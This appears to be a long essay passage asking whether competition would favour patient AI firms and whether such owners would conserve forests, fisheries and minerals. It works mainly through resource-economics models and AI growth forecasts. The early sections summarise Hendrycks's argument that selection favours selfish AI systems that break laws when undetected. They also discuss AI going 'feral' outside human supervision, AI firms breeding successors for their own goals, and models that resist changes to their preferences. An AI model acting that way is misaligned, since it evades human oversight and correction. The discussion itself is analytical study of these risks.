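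Conservation in GovSim requires very little patience. In the version used in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the pool holds up to 100 units, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to that limit. A single owner could take 50 units every round and never run out. Leaving one unit yields two a round later, so any sole owner whose β per round is above 0.5 gains by holding back.

When five agents share the pool, an agent that leaves one unit can expect to get only a fifth of the two units that grow back. Even a perfectly patient agent would lose by leaving it if it cared only about its own harvest, unless its restraint led the others to hold back too. *Theory of Scene* removes both the discussion and the hint, so the agents can coordinate only by using the pool's level and the record of past harvests.

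GovSim mainly tests cooperation and foresight. To test whether competition favours patience, researchers would need to put agents with different levels of patience (δ) in the same pool and let the successful ones multiply. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every agent in a team the same underlying model because it studies how assigned relationships change agents' behaviour.

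### Selection on values or on patience

Competition among AI systems could favour two different kinds of agent. One wants whatever helps it spread, such as more customers or more copies, for its own sake. The other wants something else but is patient and rational enough to see that it needs wealth first. For example, an AI firm whose final goal is to build a vast museum might spend its first century behaving exactly like a firm that only wants market share.

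Patience and values that suit the competition can therefore substitute for each other. A short-sighted agent can do well if its values suit the competition, and a far-sighted agent can do well with almost any values. Agents that lack both traits tend to lose. The traits stop being substitutes when winning destroys what an agent wanted, as in the race against Carlsmith's locusts.

On this view, selection acts mostly on values at first, because early AI systems are likely to be roughly as short-sighted and inconsistent as people. Values that put their holders at a disadvantage gradually disappear. Later, when agents are patient and rational enough to put growth first for as long as they need to, selection acts mostly on how well they do this, and their other values are less of a handicap. The fewer generations before such agents arrive, the more of the original values should survive, including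 any slight care for humans.

The experiments on discounting suggest that AI systems are still at the early stage, since many of the models had no consistent attitude to the future. Models also show faint signs of values that would help them spread. *Utility Engineering* scored outcomes by how much they would help similar AI systems multiply, and found that these scores were moderately correlated with what models preferred, a result it calls preliminary.

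The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to favor AI systems with selfish values. He draws on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some of the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three. He expects companies to hand over more and more decisions to them, because companies that refuse will fall behind, and he expects systems with looser constraints to outperform the rest. For example, a system that only avoids *getting caught* breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding system can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it.

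Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Altruism can evolve among relatives or where others return favours, but he doubts that humans will have either kind of relationship with advanced AI. He also expects selection to be very fast, because several generations of AI systems could pass within minutes.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. In typical natural selection, variation comes mostly from small, undirected changes, and traits pass from parents to offspring. AI developers, by contrast, make large deliberate changes, borrow ideas from competitors and keep the versions they want. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which people can select for docility and obedience. Developers can do the same even under intense competition,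 as long as buyers want obedient systems.

The comparison with breeding is also a reason to doubt that selection favors patience, because a system doesn't gain extra copies by saving when people decide how many to run. Hendrycks's conclusion and the hopeful argument both depend on AI systems prospering by their own efforts.

Boudry and Friederich accept that this could happen, and they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision. They also note that self-improving AI systems might one day direct their own breeding. An AI firm that designed its own successors would still be breeding deliberately, but it could breed for its own goals. If its model had δ = 0, it could make sure the next one did too, so patience would pass down more reliably than if customers chose each new version.

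*Utility Engineering* offers slight evidence that models would favour this, since larger models were more averse to outcomes in which their preferences changed. Patience would probably have the best chance of spreading among firms that choose their own successors, but people would have little say in what else those firms valued.

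## When it pays a patient owner to conserve a natural stock

Suppose patient AI firms owned the world's forests, fisheries and mines, each with secure title and no rival drawing on the same stock. A firm that didn't value the living Earth for its own sake would keep a stock only as long as that was profitable. Economists have a standard test for this, which they first developed for minerals.

### Hotelling's test

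In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling asked when the owner of a mine should leave the ore in the ground. Suppose the ore would bring in 100 today, after the cost of digging it out, and other investments return 5% a year. If the owner digs up the ore and invests the money, it will have 105 in a year. If it waits, it will have whatever the ore is worth by then. Waiting therefore pays if the price of the ore, net of costs, rises by at least 5% a year:

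growth in price ≥ r

Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, point out that the same rule covers anything an owner can either keep or turn into something else, including shares and bonds. A living stock differs from ore because it can grow. If a forest adds 4% to its timber each year, timber prices need to rise by only 1% for the forest to match an investment that returns 5%. The test becomes:

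growth of the stock + growth in price ≥ r

(If the standing forest also earns money, for example from a city that pays for clean water, that income counts on the left as well, as a percentage of the forest's value.)

Owners can also harvest part of a stock and keep the rest. A sparse population usually grows faster, in percentage terms, than a crowded one. Suppose a fish stock grows by 8% a year when fish are scarce, and this rate falls steadily to zero as the stock approaches its natural maximum. If prices are constant and fishing costs nothing, an owner who can earn 4% elsewhere makes the most money by holding the stock at a quarter of the maximum. At 6% the best stock is an eighth, and at 8% or more it is zero. Even if the return elsewhere were close to zero, the owner would keep only about half the maximum, because that gives the largest sustainable catch. So a stock can pass the test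 and still end up much smaller than it was.

### Species that grow slowly

In 1973, the mathematician Colin Clark concluded that even a sole owner of all the blue whales might make the most money by hunting them to extinction. Suppose there are 1,000 whales and their number can grow by 3% a year. The owner could take 30 whales a year forever. Or the owner could kill all 1,000, invest the money at 6%, and receive the value of 60 whales every year.

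Perrings and Kinzig explain that Clark's result depends on more than slow breeding. Clark also assumed that a whale's value doesn't rise fast enough to make up for slow breeding, and that only the rising cost of finding the last whales protects them.

That cost can strongly protect a stock. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, replied to a model by the economist Vernon Smith in which it is best to harvest slow-growing species to extinction. Smith had assumed that each extra fisherman catches less than the last, even when the number of fish is the same, so a small enough crew could always make a profit, however few fish remained. Sinn found this implausible for fish scattered over an ocean, and assumed instead that the catch per fisherman depends only on the number of fish. Suppose a boat costs 1,000 a day and a fish sells for 100, so the boat has to catch ten a day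 to break even. If it catches 100 a day when the sea is full, and its catch falls in proportion to the stock, fishing stops being profitable once only a tenth of the fish are left. This calculation doesn't depend on r, so the fish would survive even if their owner could earn 30% elsewhere.

*On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* (Olson and Roy, 1996) reaches a similar result for any stock that is more profitable to harvest when plentiful. In one of its examples, the stock can grow by at most about 30% per period, yet an owner with a discount rate of 45% still conserves it if it starts out large enough.

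Sinn concedes that some species lack this protection. Peruvian anchovies swim in dense schools, so catches may stay high until the last school is gone. Trees are even easier to find, and felling the last hectare of a forest costs about as much as felling the first. AI firms might also make searching very cheap. If the boat in the example cost 10 a day instead of 1,000, fishing would stay profitable until only a thousandth of the stock remained.

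Sinn's other exception is a species with a minimum viable population, below which deaths exceed births. If that minimum is a fifth of the full stock and fishing stays profitable until only a tenth is left, the species dies out. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proves the stronger result that if catching some animals is profitable even below the minimum, a sole owner should drive any sufficiently small stock to extinction, however low the discount rate. This is because a population just above the minimum recovers extremely slowly.

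Suppose a species needs at least 100 animals, and the number above 100 grows by 5% a year until the herd reaches 500. An owner with 101 animals would have to wait about 120 years for the herd to reach 500, and could then take 20 animals a year forever. At a discount rate of 2%, that future harvest is worth 91 animals today, so the owner gains by killing all 101 now. At 1%, it is worth about 600 animals, so the owner should wait. Cropper's theorem still holds at 1%, but in this example it applies only to a herd less than a thousandth of an animal above the minimum. So "any discount rate" is less alarming than it sounds, except for species that recover very slowly.

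The size of a stock matters even if there is no minimum it needs to survive. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when the interest rate exceeds a species' growth potential, extinction is the most profitable choice only if the stock is already small. Many stocks are already small. According to Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, an index of vertebrate populations worldwide has fallen by 69% since 1970. If patient owners take over late, some species may therefore no longer be worth restoring, even though they would have been worth keeping when they were more abundant.

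Taylor and Weder also show why the test needs a secure owner. Rising incomes in Asia increased demand for shark fin soup. An owner of all the sharks might have waited for higher prices, but nobody owned them, so higher demand led to more killing. In their model, when one species becomes scarce, demand can shift to those that remain, and the slowest-growing species die out first.

### Why patience is missing from the test

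The test depends on r, the return on other investments, but not on δ, the owner's impatience. Suppose a forest worth 100 gains 4% a year, while other investments return 6%. After fifty years the forest would be worth 711. If the owner felled it at once and invested the money, it would have 1,842, enough to buy two and a half such forests if any were still for sale. A perfectly patient owner cares about the fiftieth year as much as this one, so it would prefer 1,842 to 711. An impatient owner would also fell the forest, but would spend more of the money early.

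Patience can still matter indirectly, because the patience of everyone who saves helps to determine r. If patient savers came to own most of the wealth in an economy that didn't grow, r would fall to their low δ, and even slow-growing stocks would be worth keeping. In a growing economy, r also depends on the growth rate, according to the Ramsey rule (r = δ + θg). Suppose that θ = 1 and the economy grows by 2% a year. If the dominant owners have δ = 0, r is 2%, and a stock that grows by 4% a year is well worth keeping. If they have δ = 3%, r is 5%, and the same stock is worth keeping only if its price rises by at least 1% a year. So at today's growth rates, whether patient or impatient owners come to hold most of the wealth could make a real difference to forests.

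When the economy grows by 30% a year, patience makes almost no difference. Perfectly patient owners (δ = 0, with θ = 1) require a return of 30%, so conserving a stock that grows by 4% a year pays only if its price rises by at least 26% a year. Greater patience can't lower that figure, because δ is already zero. With δ = 3%, the price would have to rise by 29%. If the price doesn't rise, conserving the stock stops paying for the perfectly patient owners once the economy grows by more than 4% a year.

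### Growth and interest rates under advanced AI

Published forecasts of growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu into an extra 0.12 percentage points of growth a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect much higher figures from people close to the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas treat as growth of 100% a year.

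Moll and Imas think 4 to 5% annual growth is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Double-digit growth would require several things at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on whatever machines produce. Growth would be slower if people instead spent their money on things machines can't make more of, such as personal care or scarce materials. But even if the economy grew at 4.5%, a natural stock that grows 4% a year would fall half a percentage point short of that rate at constant prices.

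The higher growth forecasts also deserve some weight, because the hopeful argument is about an economy that AI firms run. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* simulates economies in which AI works as an independent agent and compares them with economies in which it remains a tool. In the simulations, when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, the economy grows at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045. Moll and Imas make no claim about growth in 2080 or 2100.

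Faster growth may not raise returns one for one, although it does in the Ramsey rule with θ = 1. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US output grows by 15.4% a year. The return on capital after depreciation rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. But the model leaves out the Ramsey rule's θg term, which represents the higher return savers demand when they expect to be richer. Korinek and colleagues say that adding this term could raise the return substantially. Without it, the return ranges from 6.5% to 10.3%, depending mostly on how readily new capital appears.

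*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) does include the link, and finds an interest rate of about 35% when growth reaches 30%. In its model, rates rise before transformative AI arrives. Each household's wealth at the time of arrival determines how much AI labour it will control, so households compete for capital in advance and push one-year rates to between 10% and 16%.

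A later paper by Maresca seems to reach the opposite conclusion. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors get for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%.

The table applies these estimates to a stock that grows by 4% a year.

| Estimate | Growth | Return (r) | Yearly price rise the stock needs |
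|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas, baseline, with δ = 0 and θ = 1 | 4–5% | 4–5% | 0–1% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| The same growth, with δ = 0 and θ = 1 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 11.4% |
| Maresca's later model, safe loans | 11% | About 0% | None |
| Maresca's later model, shares | 11% | Over 20% | Over 16% |
| Maresca (2025) | 30% | About 35% | About 31% |

The two rows from Maresca's later model lead to opposite conclusions, so the decision depends on which return the owner compares the forest with. If the forest would hold its value when AI shares crashed, a cautious owner might accept a low return from it, much as people pay for insurance. An owner that cared little about risk would sell the forest and buy the shares. The insurance argument is the best I know of for conservation during rapid growth that doesn't depend on rising prices, but cautious owners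 would probably protect only as much forest as they wanted for insurance.

Current interest rates are far from these extremes. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that borrowing costs after inflation were at their highest in over a decade in major economies, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Minneapolis Fed, 2026) finds that investment in data centres is pushing rates up, though weaker housing investment offsets this for now. In mid-October, thirty-year US government bonds paid 5.43% before inflation (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). With inflation of 2% or more, their real return is below 3.5%, so a natural stock that returns 4% a year after inflation would still earn more.

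These rates might mean that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of either rapid growth or human extinction should raise real interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer or to die have less reason to save. Maresca's later paper warns against reading bond markets this way, because safe rates in its model stay low even as growth takes off.

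### How long growth could last

Physical limits would stop growth of 30% a year fairly soon, at least on Earth. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect shortages of energy and chips to cap it. The most basic limit is sunlight. Humanity uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, and the sunlight that strikes the top of the atmosphere carries about 174,000 terawatts, or 8,700 times as much. Energy use would match that after about 13 doublings, or after about 12 if we count only the half of the light that reaches the ground.

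If energy use grew as fast as the economy, 13 doublings would take about 460 years at 2% growth. That is long enough for the patient owner in the earlier example, who starts with 1% of all wealth and is two points more patient than everyone else, to reach 99%. At 30% growth, the 13 doublings would take about 35 years, and the patient owner's share would rise only to 2%. Energy use might well grow more slowly than output, as machines become more efficient. But even at 15% a year, it would match the sunlight within 65 years, long before the patient owner held much of the wealth.

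Trouble would start well before the thirteenth doubling. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If machines burned fuel or ran reactors at 1% of the power of incoming sunlight, their waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. At 30% annual growth, energy use would reach that level in 17 years. Solar panels would add much less heat, but they would take up land or sea.

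Returns of 30% a year could not last for centuries, and once growth slowed, patient owners would again want to keep stocks that grow by 4% a year. But the stocks would have to survive until then. Over 35 years, money invested at 30% grows almost 10,000-fold, while a forest that grows by 4% a year roughly quadruples. Keeping the forest for those 35 years would pay as well only if each tree sold at the end for about 2,500 times its original price.

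### As goods multiply, nature gains value

A 2,500-fold rise is less implausible than it sounds, because the economy would have grown almost 10,000-fold in the same period. People that rich might pay enormous sums for the last forests. This is the strongest reply to the argument from high returns, and Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, worked out how much of that argument it answers.

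They divide everything people value into ordinary goods, which multiply, and the natural environment, which doesn't. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily people accept more of one in place of the other. If nature becomes 1% more expensive compared with goods, people cut their purchases of nature by σ% compared with goods. When the supply of nature is fixed and goods multiply, the price of nature therefore has to rise until people are content with what there is:

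growth in nature's price = (growth of goods − growth of nature) / σ

If goods grow by 30% a year and nature stays constant, the price of nature rises by 60% a year when σ = 0.5, by 30% when σ = 1 and by 15% when σ = 2. When r is 30%, conserving a stock that returns 4% a year pays only if the price rises by at least 26% a year. Conserving it therefore pays easily at σ = 0.5 and narrowly at σ = 1, but stops paying once σ exceeds about 1.15.

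Hoel and Sterner designed their model for climate policy and used much lower growth. With goods growing by 2.5% a year, δ = 1%, θ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, the usual discount rate is 4.75%, but the price of nature rises by 5% a year. Averaged over a century, the two almost cancel, so damage to nature in a hundred years counts for nearly as much as the same damage today. Nature accounts for 10% of the value of everything people enjoy at the start, 50% after 90 years and 90% after 180. At 30% growth, its share would take a little over 8 years to reach 50% and as long again to reach 90%.

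In their model, faster growth raises the price of nature, but it also raises r. Growth favors conservation if θ × σ is below 1, because the price effect is then larger, and works against it if θ × σ is above 1. An owner with θ = 2 would therefore fell a forest in some cases where an owner with θ = 1 would keep it, even if both had δ = 0. With θ = 2 and 30% growth, the required return starts out near 60%, which the rise in nature's price can barely match even with σ = 0.5.

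Much therefore depends on σ, and Hoel and Sterner admit that it is hard to say what a reasonable value is. They treat anything between 0.5 and 1 as a fair degree of substitutability. Above 1, they write, substitution is so easy that "we need hardly worry about the environment". That may be right about human welfare, but it is wrong about the forest's survival, because when people can easily do without nature, its price rises slowly and owners convert it.

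A single σ for all of nature also hides large differences. σ is very low for breathable air, which people can't replace, and higher for timber, which has good substitutes in steel and plastic. A patient owner might therefore keep the parts of a landscape that people can't replace and convert the rest, including the habitat of species that few people have heard of.

### Who would pay for it

In Hoel and Sterner's model, the same society consumes all the goods and enjoys all of nature, so as it gets richer it will pay more for nature. But an economy of AI firms could grow by 30% a year while the people who value forests received hardly any of the gains. If the AIs have no use for nature, the growth that matters for its price is growth in human spending.

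The table assumes that r is 30% and compares two cases for a stock that grows by 4%.

| σ | Price rise if human spending grows 30% a year | Result | Price rise if human spending grows 2% a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | Keep | 4% | Convert |
| 1 | 30% | Keep | 2% | Convert |
| 2 | 15% | Convert | 1% | Convert |

Two scenarios give reason to take the right-hand side seriously. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total income from work in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. People who live on wages could not bid much more for nature, but people with large shareholdings could. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes another scenario, in which a growing share of income goes to AI systems instead of the humans who own AI companies. Growth speeds up, but people don't benefit.

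However, people wouldn't need to keep a large share of the economy. With σ = 0.5, a 4% stock passes at r = 30% as long as human spending grows by at least 13% a year. It would grow that fast even if humanity's share of an economy growing 30% a year halved every five years. After 35 years, people would have less than 1% of all spending but about 76 times as much as at the start, and it would still pay to keep the forests for them. The hopeful argument is therefore stronger if it relies on people staying rich enough to want the forests than if it relies on patience.

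The owner also has to be able to collect payment for the benefits the stock provides. Hoel and Sterner note that many natural goods have no market price. People who value the existence of a wild river don't usually pay its owner, and a firm that keeps a forest can't easily charge the whole world for the carbon it stores. Perrings and Kinzig say that conservation biology began with the claim that wild species are worth less to landowners than to society. In their version of the test, the owner's choice is best for society only if the price reflects the stock's full value. A government or a charity could pay the owner the difference, if it had the money and knew which species mattered.

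Finally, the firms may bid for the same land. An owner can sell Hotelling's ore only once, but can rent out a cleared valley every year for solar panels or data centres, and that rent may rise as the economy grows. Suppose conservationists offer 100 a year to keep a valley wild, and an energy company offers 10 a year. If human spending grows by 2% a year and σ = 0.5, the conservationists' offer rises by 4% a year. If the company's offer rises by 30% a year, it overtakes the conservationists' offer in a little over ten years.

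## How low discount rates can speed up conversion

In a slowly growing economy, patient owners can push down the return on investment, r, which makes slow-growing forests more worth keeping. But a lower r can also speed up the conversion of other parts of nature, because it makes it cheaper to build a dam or open a mine, and more worthwhile to clear old trees so that young ones can grow.

### Old trees and young trees

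A very old forest barely grows, because some trees die and rot about as fast as the living ones add wood. Bulte and van Soest (1996), in *A Note on High Discount Rates and Depletion of Primary Forests*, point out that a logged forest does grow, because the remaining trees get more light and face less competition.

Suppose an old forest holds 200 cubic metres of timber per hectare, and trees that replace it grow like this:

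| Age at felling | Timber per hectare (cubic metres) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 120 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 162 | 1.8 |
| 120 | 180 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.7 |

These figures are invented, but the UN Food and Agriculture Organization uses growth of 0.5 to 2 cubic metres a year for managed tropical forest on a 60-year cycle.

An owner with a discount rate of zero who wants the most timber per year will fell trees when they are 60 years old. If it owns 6,000 hectares, it can fell 100 hectares every year. Once it has felled all the old forest, it will get 12,000 cubic metres a year forever, but no tree will be older than 60, and any species that can live only in hollow trunks and rotting logs will be gone.

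Under the earlier test, an owner should keep a stock only if its growth plus any rise in its price at least matches r. This leaves out the value of the land. Old trees take up ground where young ones could grow, so an old forest may be worth cutting even if it passes the test when r is zero.

A standing forest may also earn money. Suppose each cubic metre of timber brings in 1 after costs. At a discount rate of 5%, the forest is worth more standing than felled only if it earns at least 10.3 per hectare a year. That threshold falls to 3.5 at a rate of 1%, and to 2 at zero. Patience therefore makes this forest easier to save, but even an owner with a discount rate of zero will fell it if it earns less than 2 per hectare a year.

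A patient owner can have more reason to fell a remote forest than an impatient one. Suppose a permanent access road costs 250 per hectare, so that the first felling loses 50 and all the profit comes from later harvests of 120 every 60 years. At a discount rate of 5%, those later harvests are worth only 7 today, so the owner leaves the forest alone. At 1%, they are worth 147, so the owner builds the road. Felling becomes profitable once the discount rate falls below about 2%.

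Bulte and van Soest's model shows how regrowth can affect the speed of logging. A government wants to turn a tropical forest into farmland and gives a logging firm 50 years to clear it. The government can enforce the deadline but can't control how fast the firm moves into untouched forest. On each plot, the firm takes the large trees first and leaves the small ones to grow for a later harvest. Prices fall when the firm sells a lot of wood at once, so it has a reason to spread out the logging. The firm's discount rate is the cost of capital plus an allowance for the risk of losing its logging rights.

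A higher discount rate has two opposing effects in this model. It makes the firm want its money sooner, which speeds up logging. It also makes the later harvest less valuable today, which weakens the firm's reason to open up new plots. Suppose the small trees on one plot are worth 100 and grow by 5% a year after logging, as in the model. If the firm logs the plot immediately, they will be worth 1,147 in year 50. If it waits ten years, they will be worth 704 in year 50. The difference of 443 is worth 269 today at a discount rate of 1%, but only 9 at 8%.

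The relationship between the discount rate and how long the untouched forest lasts is an inverted U. Raising a low discount rate makes the forest last longer, but past a certain point the desire for quick money dominates, and raising the rate further makes the forest disappear sooner. Very patient and very impatient firms may therefore both use up the untouched forest early.

Bulte and van Soest chose their numbers arbitrarily, though they report that the pattern held for other values. In their model, the forest is gone after 50 years whatever the firm does, so the firm affects only the timing of the loss. They suggest that the model may explain why the economist Robert Deacon found only weak evidence that insecure ownership speeds up deforestation by raising discount rates.

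### Cheap capital

Mines, dams and roads cost a lot before they earn anything. Suppose a mine costs 1,000 to open and then earns 80 a year for twenty years. Those earnings are worth 785 today at a discount rate of 8% and 1,190 at 3%. The mine is worth opening only if the rate is below about 5%.

Farzin (1984) showed in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* that a lower discount rate can make an exhaustible resource run out sooner. Economists had assumed that it always makes the resource last longer. A lower rate makes an owner more willing to wait, but it also makes drills and mines cheaper to finance, and it can make substitutes cheaper. If solar panels cost less to finance, oil left in the ground may fetch less later, so its owner has a reason to sell it now. According to Farzin, the outcome depends on the size of the deposit and on how much capital is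 needed to extract the resource and to produce the substitute. There are always at least two ranges of deposit size for which a lower rate speeds up depletion.

These effects may roughly cancel in practice. Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, simulated the copper and coal industries and found that changing their discount rates from actual levels made little difference to the speed of extraction. That is a reason to doubt that patience would do much to conserve minerals or to deplete them faster.

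The discount rate makes a much clearer difference to large public works. The US Army Corps of Engineers planned a levee and floodwall for Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with most of the costs in the first five years and benefits over fifty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016), the benefits were 1.2 times the costs at a discount rate of 4.125%, but only 0.69 times the costs at 7%. Many dams also have early costs and late benefits. A New Jersey project that keeps adding sand to dunes and beaches was less sensitive to the rate, because its costs are spread over fifty years. Its ratio of benefits to costs fell only from 2.3 at 3.5% to 1.9 at 7%.

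Some critics of dam building therefore argued for higher discount rates. In 1971, a federal council proposed a 7% discount rate for water projects, although it estimated that the private investments those projects displaced returned about 10%. In *Evaluating Federal Water Projects*, Cicchetti, Davis and colleagues (1973) called the proposed rate "unjustifiably low" and listed it among several faults that would lead to excessive development. One of them worked for the National Audubon Society, a conservation group. *Criteria for Water Resource Development* describes the opposite worry, that most projects would fail the cost-benefit test if the rate rose from 5⅝% to 7% and then 10%.

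Cheap capital can also harm stocks that nobody owns, such as fish in the open sea. Fishers there have little reason to leave fish for later, whatever the interest rate, but cheap loans let them buy more boats, as Tisdell (2009) explains in *Notes on Biodiversity Conservation, The Rate of Interest and Discounting*.

Felling a forest also gives its owner money to invest, and Price (1991), in *Do High Discount Rates Destroy Tropical Forests*, notes that the future value of this investment is worth more today at a low discount rate. Suppose the owner sells the timber for 100 and invests the money at 5% for fifty years, ending up with 1,147. That sum is worth 161 today at a 4% discount rate and 426 at 2%. If the forest were left standing, it would pay 3 a year forever. An owner that spent this income would value it at 75 at a 4% discount rate and 150 at 2%. The more patient owner therefore values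 both options more highly, but it also has more to gain from felling.

Price thinks lower discount rates usually favour conservation in practice, partly because forest owners may not reinvest the money from logging. That reason would not apply to an AI firm that grew by reinvesting nearly everything. However, the firm would also reinvest the income from a standing forest, so it would fell a forest that yields 3% when investments yield 5%, however patient it was.

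### More capital, less land

Tisdell also points out that the effect of a lower interest rate on nature depends on why the rate has fallen. If firms see fewer projects worth funding, the rate falls and they build less. If people save more, as patient owners do, the rate also falls, but firms build more because some projects that were unprofitable at the old rate become profitable.

The extra building could be considerable. In a standard model economy where capital earns a third of all income and wears out at 5% a year, the capital stock more than doubles and output rises by 29% if patient saving lowers r from 5% to 1%. If AI has raised capital's share of income to two thirds, the same fall in r multiplies the capital stock by 4.6 and output by 2.8.

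Tisdell thinks the accumulation of man-made capital is the main cause of biodiversity loss. John Maynard Keynes thought that capital might one day become so plentiful that its return fell to zero. Tisdell replies that people might have to convert an enormous amount of nature to accumulate that much capital. Much of the world's forest might already be gone by the time a zero return made even very slow-growing forest worth keeping.

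More capital makes cleared land more productive, which is a reason to clear more. It also makes people richer in ordinary goods, so they may value the remaining species more. Which effect is stronger depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between goods and species.

Suppose a hectare would produce crops worth 100 a year if its owner cleared it, and people value the species living there at slightly more than 100, so the hectare stays wild. Patient saving then doubles the output of goods, including the crops this hectare could produce, while the amount of nature stays the same. The crops would now be worth 200. By the earlier formula for nature's price, the value of the species is multiplied by 2^(1/σ). If σ = 2, the species are worth about 141 and the owner clears the land. If σ = 0.5, they are worth about 400 and the land stays wild.

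Rowthorn and Brown reach this result in *When a High Discount Rate Encourages Biodiversity* (1999), using a growth model in which land can either produce goods or support species. When σ is above 1, a high discount rate leaves more land for species because the economy accumulates less capital.

A high rate can also preserve more land when σ is below 1, if the output effect exceeds the substitution effect. A higher interest rate makes machines more expensive, so firms may replace some machines with extra land (the substitution effect). But firms also produce less and therefore need less land (the output effect). For an AI firm that builds solar farms, the substitution effect would probably be small, because extra land produces no electricity without panels.

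Rowthorn and Brown calculate how much land a society would preserve if it fully counted the value of species. If nobody pays AI firms to keep species alive, the firms may clear the land even when σ is 0.5.

Nature can also affect how productive the machines are. In Asheim's *Paradoxical consumption behavior when economic activity has environmental effects* (2006), more machines mean heavier use of nature, and the smaller natural stock makes every machine less productive. The table converts Asheim's numerical example to yearly rates by treating each period as twenty years. The rows for 44% and 5.6% are further results from the same formulas.

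| Discount rate | Stock of machines | Nature left, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.04 | 70% |
| 17% | 0.09 | 55% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 50% |
| 5.6% | 0.12 | 48% |
| 2.5% | 0.11 | 50% |
| 0% | 0.09 | 55% |

A very impatient economy builds few machines and leaves most of nature alone. As the discount rate falls, the economy builds more machines and uses up more of nature. Below 5.6%, the trend reverses because owners care enough about later losses to build less. But even at a rate of zero, they keep only 55% of nature, because that amount gives the highest lasting consumption.

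The exact percentages mean little, because Asheim chose simple functions for illustration. But the pattern is a problem for the hopeful argument, since an agent can win by being only somewhat more patient than its rivals. If competition replaced owners who discounted at 17% with owners who discounted at 6%, this economy would end up with *less* nature. The model also assumes that whoever uses nature pays for the damage. Without that rule, nature would probably do worse.

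### Stocks that never grow back

Oil, ore and ancient groundwater don't regrow on any useful timescale. Borissov and Pakhnin (2016), in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, model an economy that uses up a resource of this kind and whose members differ in patience. Under private ownership, the most patient members eventually hold all the capital and the whole deposit, much as in Becker's model. From then on, they extract a constant share of what remains in each period:

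share extracted = 1 − β

where β is the discount factor of these most patient owners. With β = 0.99, they extract 1% a period, and half the deposit is gone after 69 periods. With β = 0.999, this takes 693 periods. Patience delays exhaustion a great deal but doesn't prevent it. After 690 periods, the owners with β = 0.99 have only a thousandth of the deposit left.

Borissov and Pakhnin compare this with public ownership, in which citizens vote on how much to extract and share the income equally. The citizen with the median discount factor decides the outcome. If the median β is 0.95, the public extracts 5% of what remains each period, and half the deposit is gone within 14 periods. So if the most patient are a minority, handing the deposit to them slows extraction, and in this case competition that favours patience helps conserve a natural stock.

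It also makes the economy grow faster in the long run, because the supply of the resource shrinks by 1% a period instead of 5%. Suppose technology improves by 2% a period, capital earns 30% of income and the resource earns 10%. Borissov and Pakhnin's formula gives growth of 2.7% under private ownership and 2.1% under public ownership. Under the Ramsey rule with θ = 1, that 0.6-point difference in growth raises r by 0.6 percentage points too. So the patience that makes the ore last longer could make a slow-growing forest less worth keeping than it would be under public ownership.

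Extraction costs nothing in this model, so the model leaves out the cheaper drills and mines in Farzin's argument. Borissov and Pakhnin also warn that private ownership increases inequality, which could make people less patient or force the economy to waste output on keeping the peace. If inequality is high enough, public ownership may lead to faster growth and, where people become less patient, to slower extraction. They find that a suitable tax on income from capital could avoid the problem while keeping the deposit privately owned.

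### When impatience does destroy nature

The usual view that high discount rates harm nature holds when an owner can turn a living stock into cash quickly and cheaply, as with Clark's whales.

Tisdell thinks this is a special case. Clearing land or replacing one species with another usually costs money first and pays later, so he expects higher interest rates to help biodiversity more often than they harm it. He supports this with examples rather than a count of real cases, so it is fairly weak evidence that patience usually does harm. Clearing can also pay quickly, as when old timber stands near an existing road and is cheap to turn into cash.

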